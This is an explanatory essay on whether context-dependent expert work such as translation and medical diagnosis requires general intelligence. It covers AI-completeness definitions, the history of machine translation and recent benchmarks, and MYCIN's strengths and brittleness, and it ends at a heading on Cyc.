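# Does expert work require general intelligence? The argument that context-dependent tasks are AGI-complete

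## What it means to say a task needs general intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a task *AI-complete*, or AGI-complete, when they believe that no machine without general intelligence could do it as well as a skilled person. Tasks given this label include understanding ordinary language, driving through a city, conducting foreign policy and doing original mathematics. If the label is right, nobody can automate such work until there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

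A general system can do, or quickly learn, tasks across many unrelated fields, while a narrow system, such as a chess program, can do only one kind of task. Generality in this sense comes in degrees, though some writers treat it as something a system either has or lacks.

Suppose a manager writes to an assistant that Anna can't make Thursday and asks to move the meeting. A calendar program can look up everyone's free hours and propose Monday. The assistant knows that the client flies home on Friday, so Monday is useless. That fact is *context*, meaning information outside the stated problem that one needs to interpret or solve it. The assistant also knows that the meeting exists to get Anna's signature, and that annoying the client would do more harm than annoying a colleague. Such knowledge forms a *conceptual model*, a connected body of concepts, causes and priorities that the assistant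 uses to decide which facts about the week matter. Answering this scheduling request well therefore takes some knowledge of contracts and of people.

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other NP problem into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all. Calling a problem AI-complete therefore suggested that it was very hard and that solving it would solve the other problems in AI. Erik Mueller's 1987 dissertation on daydreaming used the term in this sense.

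Roman Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) reprints the definition of "AI-complete" from the 1991 Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang. The term describes problems whose solution presupposes human-level machine intelligence and that are "just too hard". The entry's examples are vision and natural language. Both may look like parts an engineer could build separately, but all attempts as of 1991 had foundered on "the amount of context information and 'intelligence' they seem to require". The last edition of the Jargon File repeats that sentence with only the year changed, to 2003.

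### The bottleneck argument

People who use the term seldom write out the reasoning behind it. In full it goes roughly as follows.

1. Doing the task at expert level takes context that the statement of the task leaves out.
2. Nobody can list that context in advance, because almost any fact about the world might turn out to matter.
3. A system must therefore pick out the relevant facts for itself, and for that it needs a conceptual model of the field and its surroundings.
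4. Only general intelligence provides such a model. So no narrow system can do the task at expert level.
5. A system with such a model could apply it to any other cognitive task. So a system that does this task is already an AGI.
6. AGI is far off. So the automation of this task is far off too.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a similar argument about translation in 1960. Few people would dispute premise 1. Premise 2 is plausible for a whole job but often false for the part an employer wants done. Premise 4 looks like the weakest, because its support is mostly a record of failed attempts, which we would expect to see whether a narrow solution is impossible or merely undiscovered.

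Steps 1 to 4 make up the *necessity claim*, that nothing can do the task at expert level without general understanding. Step 5 is the *sufficiency claim*, that a system able to do the task could also do every other cognitive task. Step 6 is the *difficulty claim*, that the task is far from being automated because it needs general intelligence. The word "complete" encourages people to treat these as one claim, but any one of them can be true when the other two are false.

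Reviewing a contract, for instance, may well require a broad understanding of how people behave. A system with that understanding might still fall short of AGI because it couldn't follow a film or remember what happened last week. Such systems might arrive soon, and if they do, only the necessity claim will have been true.

The sufficiency claim can also hold on its own, under a definition that Chow (2007) proposed in *AI-completeness*, a post to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Under this definition, a problem is AI-complete if the *methods* that produce a solver for it would also produce solvers for every other problem requiring intelligence. The first program to do the task could then be entirely narrow, and could appear next year, even though the methods used to build it would work for all the other problems.

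The difficulty claim is based on the necessity claim, but its forecast can come true for other reasons. For example, people may keep doing plumbing for a long time because robots lack good hands, even if plumbing requires little general intelligence.

In practice, people base their decisions on the forecast. Latent Space's *What is AGI-hard* (2022), an essay for people who build AI products, recommended using the label to end debates. It said that builders without a plan for AGI should assume an AGI-hard problem is impossible or not worth working on. The essay's author had tried a Chinese conversation app built on the language model GPT-3. The app kept talking fluently at a level too hard for a rusty learner, where a human tutor would have slowed down. Slowing down takes some theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person knows and feels. The author concluded that if theory of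 mind is AGI-hard, nobody should try to build a tutor that adjusts its level, and suspected the same of turning a work ticket into code. These decisions about where to put money and effort rested on an untested claim that the tasks require general intelligence.

### What counts as general

Whether a task needs general intelligence depends on what "general" covers. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, and gives each 10 percent of the score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. This unevenness counts against the sufficiency claim, since a system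 can evidently excel at one ability without having the others. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialized know-how, and they do not offer the measure as a direct predictor of automation.

Other definitions focus on learning. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) surveys several, including François Chollet's (the ability to generalize and acquire new skills) and Pei Wang's (adaptation with limited resources). Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure scores an agent across all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. According to the survey, this measure is flawed because what counts as simple depends on the choice of a reference computer, and a suitable choice makes any software agent optimal.

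*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that any definition of AGI depends on a choice of which tasks count. Without a restriction, "any task" includes determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, and no algorithm can solve it in every case. If someone restricts the tasks to a set that one system can master, "general" means only that the system can master that set. The sufficiency claim is therefore empty until its defender names the tasks, for example by defining AGI by what people can do.

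### The formal version

Several computer scientists have tried to make AI-completeness as rigorous as the concept it is modeled on. Their main tool is the oracle, an imaginary black box from the theory of computation that answers one kind of question on request. Theorists use it to work out what else would become easy if that kind of question were easy. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) uses a person as the oracle. According to a University of Illinois page on the project, Amir was motivated by the view that AI researchers had missed the core computational issue by separating problems into elements and solving those in isolation.

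Shahaf and Amir's human-assisted Turing machine is an ordinary Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that can ask a human questions. In the simplest version, the person answers certain kinds of yes-or-no questions correctly in a fixed time. Shahaf and Amir also describe versions in which longer questions take longer to answer, the person is right only with some probability, or payment improves the answers.

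The work an algorithm requires is then measured by two quantities, one for the person and one for the machine. Suppose the machine relays a conversation of *n* sentences to a hidden person. If the person remembers the conversation, the work on each side grows in proportion to *n*. If the person forgets everything between messages, the machine has to resend the history each time. It sends 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 sentences in total, so its work grows with the square of *n*.

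Yampolskiy built a classification on this device. The Human Oracle is a function that takes text and returns text, and it can do whatever any human mind can do. An AI problem is a problem the Human Oracle can solve. The definitions also use polynomial time and reduction. A computation takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Reducing problem A to problem B means showing how a solver for B would also solve A.

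- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every AI problem into it.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time, whether or not people can solve it.
- A problem is AI-easy if a computer with an oracle for some AI problem could solve it in polynomial time.

An exchange on Chow's mailing list shows why "AI-complete" and "AI-hard" need separate definitions. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, conceded in *AI-completeness* (2007) that nobody had proved any problem AI-complete, but suggested that deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid might be. Shipman (2007) replied under the same title that this problem looked AI-hard, and would be AI-complete only if people could compute things that no computer can. No algorithm decides validity in every case, so the problem is probably beyond people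 too.

Yampolskiy starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden party and tries to tell whether it is a machine. People can pass the test, so it is an AI problem. Any other AI problem can be posed within it, because the judge can type the problem as a question and expect the solution as the answer. The test is therefore AI-complete. The proof is short because it relies mostly on definitions, but it has a gap. The Human Oracle has the powers of the best human minds, whereas a judge would expect most people to be unable to solve a hard problem in topology, so a machine that solved it at once might fail the test.

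Question answering is also an AI problem, because people can do it. A perfect question-answerer could be used to pass the Turing test. Suppose the judge writes that her sister has just had twins, and asks how many presents that makes at Christmas, given that she already had one nephew. A simple program turns the conversation so far into a question about what a person would reply next. The question-answerer returns "three", the program passes it on, and the judge does not notice that a machine replied. Since every AI problem reduces to the Turing test, every AI problem also reduces to question answering, which makes question answering AI-complete.

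Even in the formal version, the difficulty comes from context. Yampolskiy adds the condition that the questions must be able to carry information from earlier in the conversation. Machines such as IBM's Watson, which did very well against human champions of the quiz show Jeopardy, could already handle stand-alone queries.

Chess is not AI-complete, because that would require encoding any question a judge might ask as a chess position, and most questions are too long to fit. A board has 64 squares, each empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece, so a position can hold fewer than 240 bits, or about thirty typed characters.

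Any message from the judge in a Turing test can be turned into a programming assignment, "write a program that replies to this as an average human would." A system that could complete any such assignment would therefore pass the test. But Yampolskiy holds that programming is not itself an AI problem, because people can't complete some assignments, such as "Write a program to pass Turing Test". On this view, programming is AI-hard but not AI-complete.

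### Every case, or most cases

The definitions require a solver to handle every instance of a problem, including the ones that never come up. The classification of programming therefore depends on a general problem that few working programmers have ever been assigned.

A task's worst cases can be far harder than its ordinary ones. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an extreme example involving programs that translate mathematical prose into the formal language of a proof assistant. A program that always translated faithfully would have to solve problems harder than any with a finite place on the solvability complexity index, a scale that includes problems well beyond what computers can solve. This rules out a translator that never errs, but one that is nearly always right about the papers mathematicians actually write remains possible.

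In 2003, Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues used a definition closer to working life in a paper on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. As Yampolskiy summarizes it, an AI problem consists of a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and the right answers. A program solves the problem if, within a time limit, it has at least a stated probability of correctly answering an instance drawn from that distribution. The problem counts as hard if no current program can solve it and AI researchers agree that such a program is hard to find.

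Yampolskiy remarks that this makes hardness a matter of consensus. That is true, but it also makes hardness depend on which cases come up and how often the answer is right, the two things an employer would ask about. If nineteen in twenty requests to move a meeting require only a free hour, a calendar program with no information about who Anna is will be right 95 percent of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong answer to the twentieth request would do.

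### Ways around the argument

The simplest way to avoid the argument is to restrict the task until no open-ended context remains. Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, observed that the rule-based programs of the time needed tightly constrained domains and failed whenever a task went beyond what their programmers had anticipated. The person who restricts the task may also supply much of the intelligence needed to solve it. A Bongard problem, for example, shows two sets of six simple drawings, and the solver must find the rule that separates them. In 2018 Kharagorgiev turned this open-ended puzzle into classification with a fixed set of answers, which a neural network could learn. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) credits most of the resulting system's intelligence to Kharagorgiev.

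Sometimes the task doesn't have to change because it has a shortcut, a regularity that gives the right answer without the understanding people thought the task needed. Memorizing test answers is a disreputable shortcut. Other shortcuts are real patterns in the world, and they work as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

Another way is to search with a checker, an automatic test of whether an answer is right, such as a game score, a test suite or a proof assistant. The system tries enormous numbers of candidates and keeps those that pass. Chow described how this worked in Othello. Good human players rely on concepts such as mobility, which means keeping many moves open for oneself and few for the opponent. Once computers were powerful enough, they needed only a few such concepts to surpass people. However, a checker doesn't help with anything it doesn't test. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*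 warns that a proof assistant can certify a formal proof of a statement that is not quite the one the mathematician wrote.

People can also handle the hard cases themselves. In Cyphermint, a check-cashing system that Yampolskiy mentions, human workers compared a snapshot of the customer with the picture taken at enrollment. *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* (Crouser, Hescott and Chang, 2014) proposes a way to quantify such human work as part of an algorithm, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, 2025) applies oracle machines to automated decision systems that people oversee. Unless the human work is counted in some such way, a company can advertise a service as automatic while its staff supply the general intelligence.

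Finally, premises 1 to 4 may be correct, but generality may be easier to achieve than expected. The necessity claim would then still hold, but the difficulty claim would be false. Large language models are the obvious candidates for this kind of generality. They are neural networks that learn to predict text and usually get further training to follow instructions and solve problems. Their makers did not design them for contract law or for tutoring in Chinese, and scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale rose from 27 to 57 percent in two years.

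### The AI effect

Once a machine can do a task, people often decide that the task did not take intelligence after all. This tendency is called the AI effect. Latent Space quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that AI "is whatever hasn't been done yet". In 1988, Mallery described the same thing from inside the laboratory, where a technique has an almost mystical aura when it first appears and ends up as an ordinary tool. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute force.

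The critics had a point, since Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. Chow's argument that tic-tac-toe is not AI-complete is similar and sound, because the methods that solve tic-tac-toe don't help us work out how to produce original mathematics. But if the only evidence that a task needs general intelligence is that no machine has done it, nothing that happens later can count against the claim. If a narrow system does the task, defenders of the argument can say that it never needed general intelligence, and if a broad system does it, they can say that it did.

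In *AI-completeness*, posted to the same mailing list, Harris (2007) responded to a suggestion that writing bestselling novels might be AI-complete. Harris pointed to a neural network that predicted films' income from their plots, and added that allowing a very large neural network as a solution seemed "like cheating". A rule against such solutions could rule out every counterexample to the argument by disqualifying any system that does the task.

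According to *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007), most philosophers hold a similar-sounding but more careful position, that passing the Turing test is not sufficient for intelligence. They may be right, but their view is about what goes on inside a successful machine, whereas the bottleneck argument is a prediction about which machines will succeed. A narrow system that does expert work therefore refutes the bottleneck argument, whether or not the system understands anything.

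For that to happen, someone has to say beforehand what the task is, how well an expert does it, and which systems count as narrow. The same terms have to apply to people who expect automation soon, because they can always narrow the definition of a task until some machine can do it.

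## Machine translation

*The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) defined the task as "fully automatic high quality translation", in which a machine produces a finished translation of a text with no human help. The standard was the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes.

The logician Bar-Hillel estimated that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full time, at a cost of about three million dollars a year, and several groups expected a working system soon. One group at Georgetown University had sorted the Russian words in a body of chemistry texts into some 300 classes of meaning, and claimed that its program could therefore give a single, adequate English version of such a text. Bar-Hillel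 disagreed and offered to produce Russian sentences that would make any such program print gibberish or, worse, a sensible but wrong translation. He thought he could almost prove that the goal was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

### "The box was in the pen"

The proof is in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the survey (Bar-Hillel 1960). In its example, a boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Suppose, for simplicity, that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. A translator into French has to choose between these meanings because French has a different word for each. Anyone who knows English picks the enclosure at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do so, except by an arbitrary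 rule that would fail on the next example.

Most researchers thought the answer lay in a memorandum that Warren Weaver sent to about two hundred acquaintances in July 1949. Weaver proposed that a machine should look at the *N* words on either side of an ambiguous word. A large enough *N* would settle the meaning, so the practical problem was to find how small *N* could be. Bar-Hillel replied that the surrounding words settle the meaning only for intelligent readers, who already know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Increasing *N* would not give the machine this knowledge, because Little John's story never mentions these sizes, and even a whole book about him would leave them out, since its author would expect every reader to know them.

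Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why nobody could give the machine that fact. He answered that the next sentence would need a different fact, so the machine would have to have a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. He called this "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and in 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

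Bar-Hillel made most of the bottleneck argument, but he never suggested the sufficiency claim, that a machine able to translate could do all other mental work.

Little John's story is actually an easier test than it looks. Small boys and toys turn up more often near playpens than near fountain pens, so a program that only counted which words occur together could pick the right meaning and know nothing about size. That would be a shortcut. The appendix also contains a harder test, which Bar-Hillel used against translation by thesaurus. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" consist of exactly the same words, so a program that only counts neighbors must treat "pen" alike in both and get one of them wrong. (Winograd schemas, a later test of language understanding, also rely on small changes that reverse the answer.)

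### The last 20 percent

Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur. He was ready to assume that they are rare in some scientific texts and that a whole article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes occur, anyone who promises the quality of a qualified translator needs a human post-editor to correct the machine's output. He thought combining machines with post-editors was well worth doing, and that the dream of full automation had delayed it because researchers and their sponsors were waiting for fully automatic translation instead of building partly automated translation centers.

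Bar-Hillel also explained why the goal looked closer than it was. Combining every possible meaning of every word may give a twenty-word Russian sentence tens of thousands of English renderings. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four. Only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 renderings remain, and the work seems almost done. Bar-Hillel called this an instance of the "80% fallacy". He argued that the remaining 20 percent would take many times the effort of the first 80, and that a few percent would stay out of reach.

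Some groups proposed printing the most frequent meaning of each ambiguous word and accepting a few wrong sentences. Bar-Hillel considered this dangerous, because a reader of smooth, grammatical text has few clues that a sentence is mistaken. He preferred a machine that printed several options and let the post-editor choose. Even if researchers could count word frequencies reliably, he wanted them to give the counts to the post-editor and never let the machine choose by frequency alone.

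Bar-Hillel also predicted in the survey that the group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have to turn to learning machines if it kept aiming at full automation. He thought machines that could not learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never produce consistently good translations. This is hard to reconcile with "no imaginable program". He did not develop the idea, and his argument against the encyclopedia covers only knowledge that somebody supplies to the machine.

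### Learning from text

Statistical translation, the leading approach from the 1990s to the mid-2010s, did let machines decide by frequency. Its main material was parallel text, meaning documents that exist in two languages, such as the records of the Canadian parliament. To translate an English sentence *e*, the program looks for the French sentence *f* with the largest value of

P(*f*) × P(*e* | *f*).

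The first factor is the probability of *f* as a piece of French, which the program estimates from French text alone. The second is the probability that the English counterpart of *f* is *e*, which it estimates from parallel text.

Suppose the program has to choose between *stylo*, a writing pen, and *parc*, which can mean a playpen but usually means a park. Parallel text might favor *stylo* by 50 to 1, because "pen" rarely means a playpen. French text might favor "dans le parc" over "dans le stylo" by 200 to 1. *Parc* then wins by 4 to 1, and the program translates the sentence about Little John's box correctly, mainly because French people write so much about things in parks. If the program's model of French covers only two or three words at a time, it will also wrongly choose *parc* when translating "The ink was in the pen".

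Neural translation replaced this method in the mid-2010s. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts the list according to the other words in the sentence, so it can translate "pen" into different French words after "ink" and after "box", even if the phrase was not in its training data. Translations became much more fluent and were good enough for many everyday purposes. But a network trained only on translated sentences can learn about playpens only from the information in those sentences.

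Large language models train on text of every kind, most of it never translated. In that text, toddlers climb out of playpens and people put writing pens in their pockets. A model that confused the two kinds of pen would predict such passages badly, and training adjusts the network's parameters to make bad predictions rarer. With enough text, the network comes to handle the two kinds of pen differently where size matters, though it contains no entry giving the size of either. Nobody has to think of each fact first, as researchers did when they tried to write down common sense by hand.

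### The 2025 evaluation

The field's main public test is a yearly competition at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares 60 systems. Participating teams submitted 36, and the organizers added 24 language models and online translation services.

The organizers deliberately chose difficult texts. Their English news consisted of opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than reports of events. For news, speech and social media, they also used a model that predicts machine translation quality from the original text alone, and kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality. The other texts included fiction, school exercises and dialogues. Systems received whole documents, so they could use information from earlier paragraphs.

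Translation agencies supplied human translations, called references, for 15 of the 16 language pairs in the human evaluation. An automatic ranking first narrowed the systems to about 18 per pair. For most pairs, annotators then marked each error as minor or major and gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues describe the annotators as professional, but their backgrounds varied. For example, professional translators judged Estonian and Icelandic; linguists, researchers and students judged Czech; and a paid online crowd judged Russian.

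Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from Google, came first or joint first among the machines in 14 of the 16 language pairs. The human reference translations reached the top group that statistical tests could separate from the rest in 6 of 15 pairs, and Gemini matched or beat them in 10.

The agencies' translators were professionals, but they did not edit their work as heavily as a publisher would edit a novel, so the comparison is with ordinary professional work. The judgments were also noisy, with correlations between annotators ranging from 0.17 for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. In the Serbian results, a researcher found that annotators had passed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors. When the researcher annotated 40 documents afresh, Gemini again had fewer errors than the human translator, although slightly more of the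 human version departed from the English wording and sounded completely natural (about 4 percent of words, against 3.5 percent for Gemini). A larger gap in the evidence is that the organizers picked subjects that people without specialist training could judge. They did not include patents and contracts, where much expert translation is done.

Quality also depended heavily on the language. The human translation into Icelandic scored ten points higher than Gemini's. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote standard Arabic instead. When asked for Maasai, they often wrote Swahili, and Gemini's first place there means little because it scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human reference scored 9.6. The organizers also ran six test suites, collections of texts that outside researchers design to expose particular weaknesses. The best systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, complicated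 sentences and specialist terms, and in some language pairs with grammatical gender.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to add instructions to each text, such as a glossary or a required level of formality, and to count a failure to follow them as an error. It also encouraged the people preparing references to post-edit machine output instead of translating from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic ranking of the 2026 entries, separate from the official human evaluation. Post-edited human translations came first or second in every language pair that included them, with an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for translations that people wrote from scratch. Post-editing may give the best results, as Bar-Hillel would have expected, or the automatic ranking may just favor translations that stay close to the structure of the original.

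### Sentences that still defeat machines

Bar-Hillel offered to concoct sentences that no program could translate. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) does this on a large scale, with 3,456 examples in 109 languages collected from volunteers who set out to defeat the leading systems. One closely resembles his example of the box in the pen: "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." A Czech translation has to mark the nurses as male or female. Only men can hold a men's record, so the nurses must be men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine word.

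For each example, the contributor wrote a correct translation and one or more rules that any good translation must satisfy. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules in roughly 40 percent of the examples used for scoring. Zouhar and colleagues accepted an example only if at least eight of the ten systems shown to its contributor had failed it, so this figure does not estimate everyday quality. Contributors made ten attempts, on average, for each example they could submit. Someone looking for such sentences can therefore find them fairly easily, but most sentences are not like that, much as Bar-Hillel supposed.

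The models seem to contain much of the knowledge that these sentences require. When Zouhar and colleagues gave a group of models the rules before they translated, the average success rate rose from 7 to 90 percent. When the models first had to write such rules themselves, it rose only to 13 percent. Some rules nearly state the answer (the one for the nurses rules out the usual feminine word), so the rise to 90 percent overstates the knowledge in the models. Still, the results suggest that the harder part is identifying which fact matters in a given sentence. In one Italian example, a speaker asks how to say *formaggio* in English, and most models produced "How do you say cheese in English?" They could clearly translate the word but failed to account for the fact that translating it would make the question pointless.

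People can also miss such mistakes. In a smaller study, annotators fluent in both languages gave the human translations 81 out of 100 and Gemini's 77. After seeing the rules, they gave them 91 and 68. This supports Bar-Hillel's worry about smooth but wrong translations.

### Whether translation needs a general model

Bar-Hillel correctly argued that good translation takes knowledge of the world, but he wrongly inferred that no program could have this knowledge because nobody could list the facts involved. The claim that translation requires general intelligence is stronger, and the fact that a general model won in 14 language pairs looks like good evidence for it.

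But the best specialized systems were not far behind. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small language model with 7 billion parameters that was further trained for translation, was the best of the smaller open systems in 10 language pairs. The automatic ranking put it first in every human-evaluated pair except Bhojpuri, but human judges placed it lower, perhaps because its makers had used similar automatic scores in training. The table gives average human scores out of 100 from Kocmi and colleagues.

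| English into | Human reference | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.2 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 87.1 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 3.2 |

Another specialized system, Algharb, came first in Chinese with a score of 88.4. So specialized systems could beat both Gemini and the human reference in a language with plenty of training material.

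These specialists are hard to use as evidence for either side, because they began as general language models. Shy-hunyuan-MT is based on Hunyuan and Algharb on Qwen 3, and both learned from a great deal of ordinary text before being trained to translate. All but one of the outside teams in 2025 used such models. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry built from general models that draft and refine several translations, then compare them in pairs and vote on the best.

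Systems with narrower training did much worse. NLLB, a network that Meta trained only to translate, scored 24 in Icelandic against Gemini's 78, and 54 in Serbian against 94. But NLLB is older and far smaller than Gemini, and the networks that teams trained from scratch for the 2025 competition had fewer than a billion parameters. A fair test would need a translation-only system as large as Gemini and trained on as much text. General training isn't enough on its own either. The general model Command A and its translation version both passed only about 2 percent of the examples that Zouhar and colleagues collected.

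So the evidence supports a weaker form of the necessity claim, that a system needs broad knowledge of the world to translate at a professional level. The results don't suggest that it must also be able to plan a research project or run a company. Training on a wide range of text may be enough, and a system can keep the benefit after its developers specialize it for one task.

The sufficiency claim fails. Gemini matched or beat professional references in most language pairs in the same year that GPT-5, another leading general model, was still far from AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which ranked level with the human reference in Korean, is an even less plausible candidate for AGI.

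The difficulty claim has a more mixed record. Researchers who expected full automation within a few years of 1960 were wrong by decades, and a sponsor who followed Bar-Hillel's advice to pay for post-editors would have spent the money well. His "80% fallacy" also describes the history fairly well, since early programs soon produced output that an expert could use and the rest took more than half a century. But he expected the last part to remain impossible, and anyone who expected it to arrive only with AGI would have predicted too late a date. He also assumed that the effort would have to go into translation, but much of it went into models that predict text in general, which improved translation as a by-product.

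## Expert systems and the attempt to write down common sense

Bar-Hillel thought that a machine would need a universal encyclopedia to translate well, and that nobody could write one. In the 1970s, programmers tried to do without one by choosing fields narrow enough that they could write down most of the knowledge an expert uses. They built *expert systems*, programs that contain specialists' knowledge of one field, usually as if-then rules. In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing such an encyclopedia.

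### MYCIN

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on antibiotics for infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) explains how it worked. One of its rules applies to an organism the laboratory has not yet identified. If the organism is rod-shaped, grows in air and is Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), there is strong evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. The rule has a *certainty factor* of 0.8, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true).

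The program works backward from its goal. The choice of drug depends on the organism, so the program looks up every rule that draws a conclusion about the organism's identity. The conditions of those rules become new goals, which it tries to establish with further rules. It prompts the doctor for whatever the rules can't supply, such as the result of a stain.

MYCIN calculates the certainty of a conclusion by multiplying the certainty of the rule's weakest condition by the rule's own factor. If the doctor is 0.9 certain of the stain and more certain of the other conditions, the rule above gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A second rule that supports the same conclusion at 0.5 adds half of the remaining difference between 0.72 and 1, so the total becomes 0.72 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.86.

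MYCIN, an expert system for bacterial infections, had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. The early version used 65 kinds of clinical fact, such as the patient's allergies or the site of a culture. Even for this one area of medicine, Shortliffe, who wrote the program, called it "a dubious assumption at present" that the kinds of fact listed in advance covered everything clinically relevant about a patient.

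*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a doctor unfamiliar with its methods chose from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a senior fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed drugs based on the same written summaries. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received, put the ten prescriptions for each case in random order and sent them to be judged by eight specialists at other institutions, who did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer.

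| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Average of faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

MYCIN scored two ratings higher than the best specialist, which means little with only ten cases, but it was clearly performing at a specialist's level. No prescriber scored very high, partly because the judges disagreed. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges, but the other four rejected it because they wanted a second drug. MYCIN's great advantage was that it always checked for rare diseases. One patient had headaches and other symptoms for a week before admission, a subtle clue to tuberculous meningitis,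 and five of the nine human prescriptions would have done nothing against the disease.

MYCIN was a narrow system that did expert work, but people had done much of the job before it started. They had examined the patients, decided which findings to record and written summaries containing what a prescriber needed. MYCIN's success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that expert work requires general intelligence.

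### Brittleness

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, accepted that MYCIN performed as well as experts when people used it as intended. But a program can have information only about the kinds of things its variables can represent. MYCIN's variables represented bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It had no concept of a doctor, an illness or death. It barely had a concept of a patient, since it collected facts about one patient per session and never compared patients.

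If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of cholera long before then.

McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, connects this mistake with how MYCIN handled time. MYCIN could use how long a headache had lasted as a clue, but its rules went from findings to treatment without predicting what would happen next. Users could not ask it what penicillin would do to a particular patient, or when the patient might go home. In cholera, the antibiotic kills bacteria while the damaged intestine is losing fluid. McCarthy considered representing such simultaneous events conveniently to be a major unsolved problem.

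McCarthy called programs like this *brittle* because they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't detect when a case is beyond their limits. When a user entered a bacterium missing from its list, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, MYCIN at least returned "unrecognized response". Its cholera advice was more dangerous because it looked just like good advice.

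A brittle program can still be useful if its user has common sense. A doctor who sees a patient with cholera, for example, knows to replace the lost fluids. In the discussion at the end of *Common Sense Reasoning*, also from the 1984 lecture, McCarthy said that the doctor had to supply the common sense and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. But nobody had put MYCIN into routine use. Some experts told McCarthy that it would be fine to sell if someone kept it up to date. Others thought it was far from ready because it could not detect when a case was beyond its knowledge.

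### The plan for Cyc

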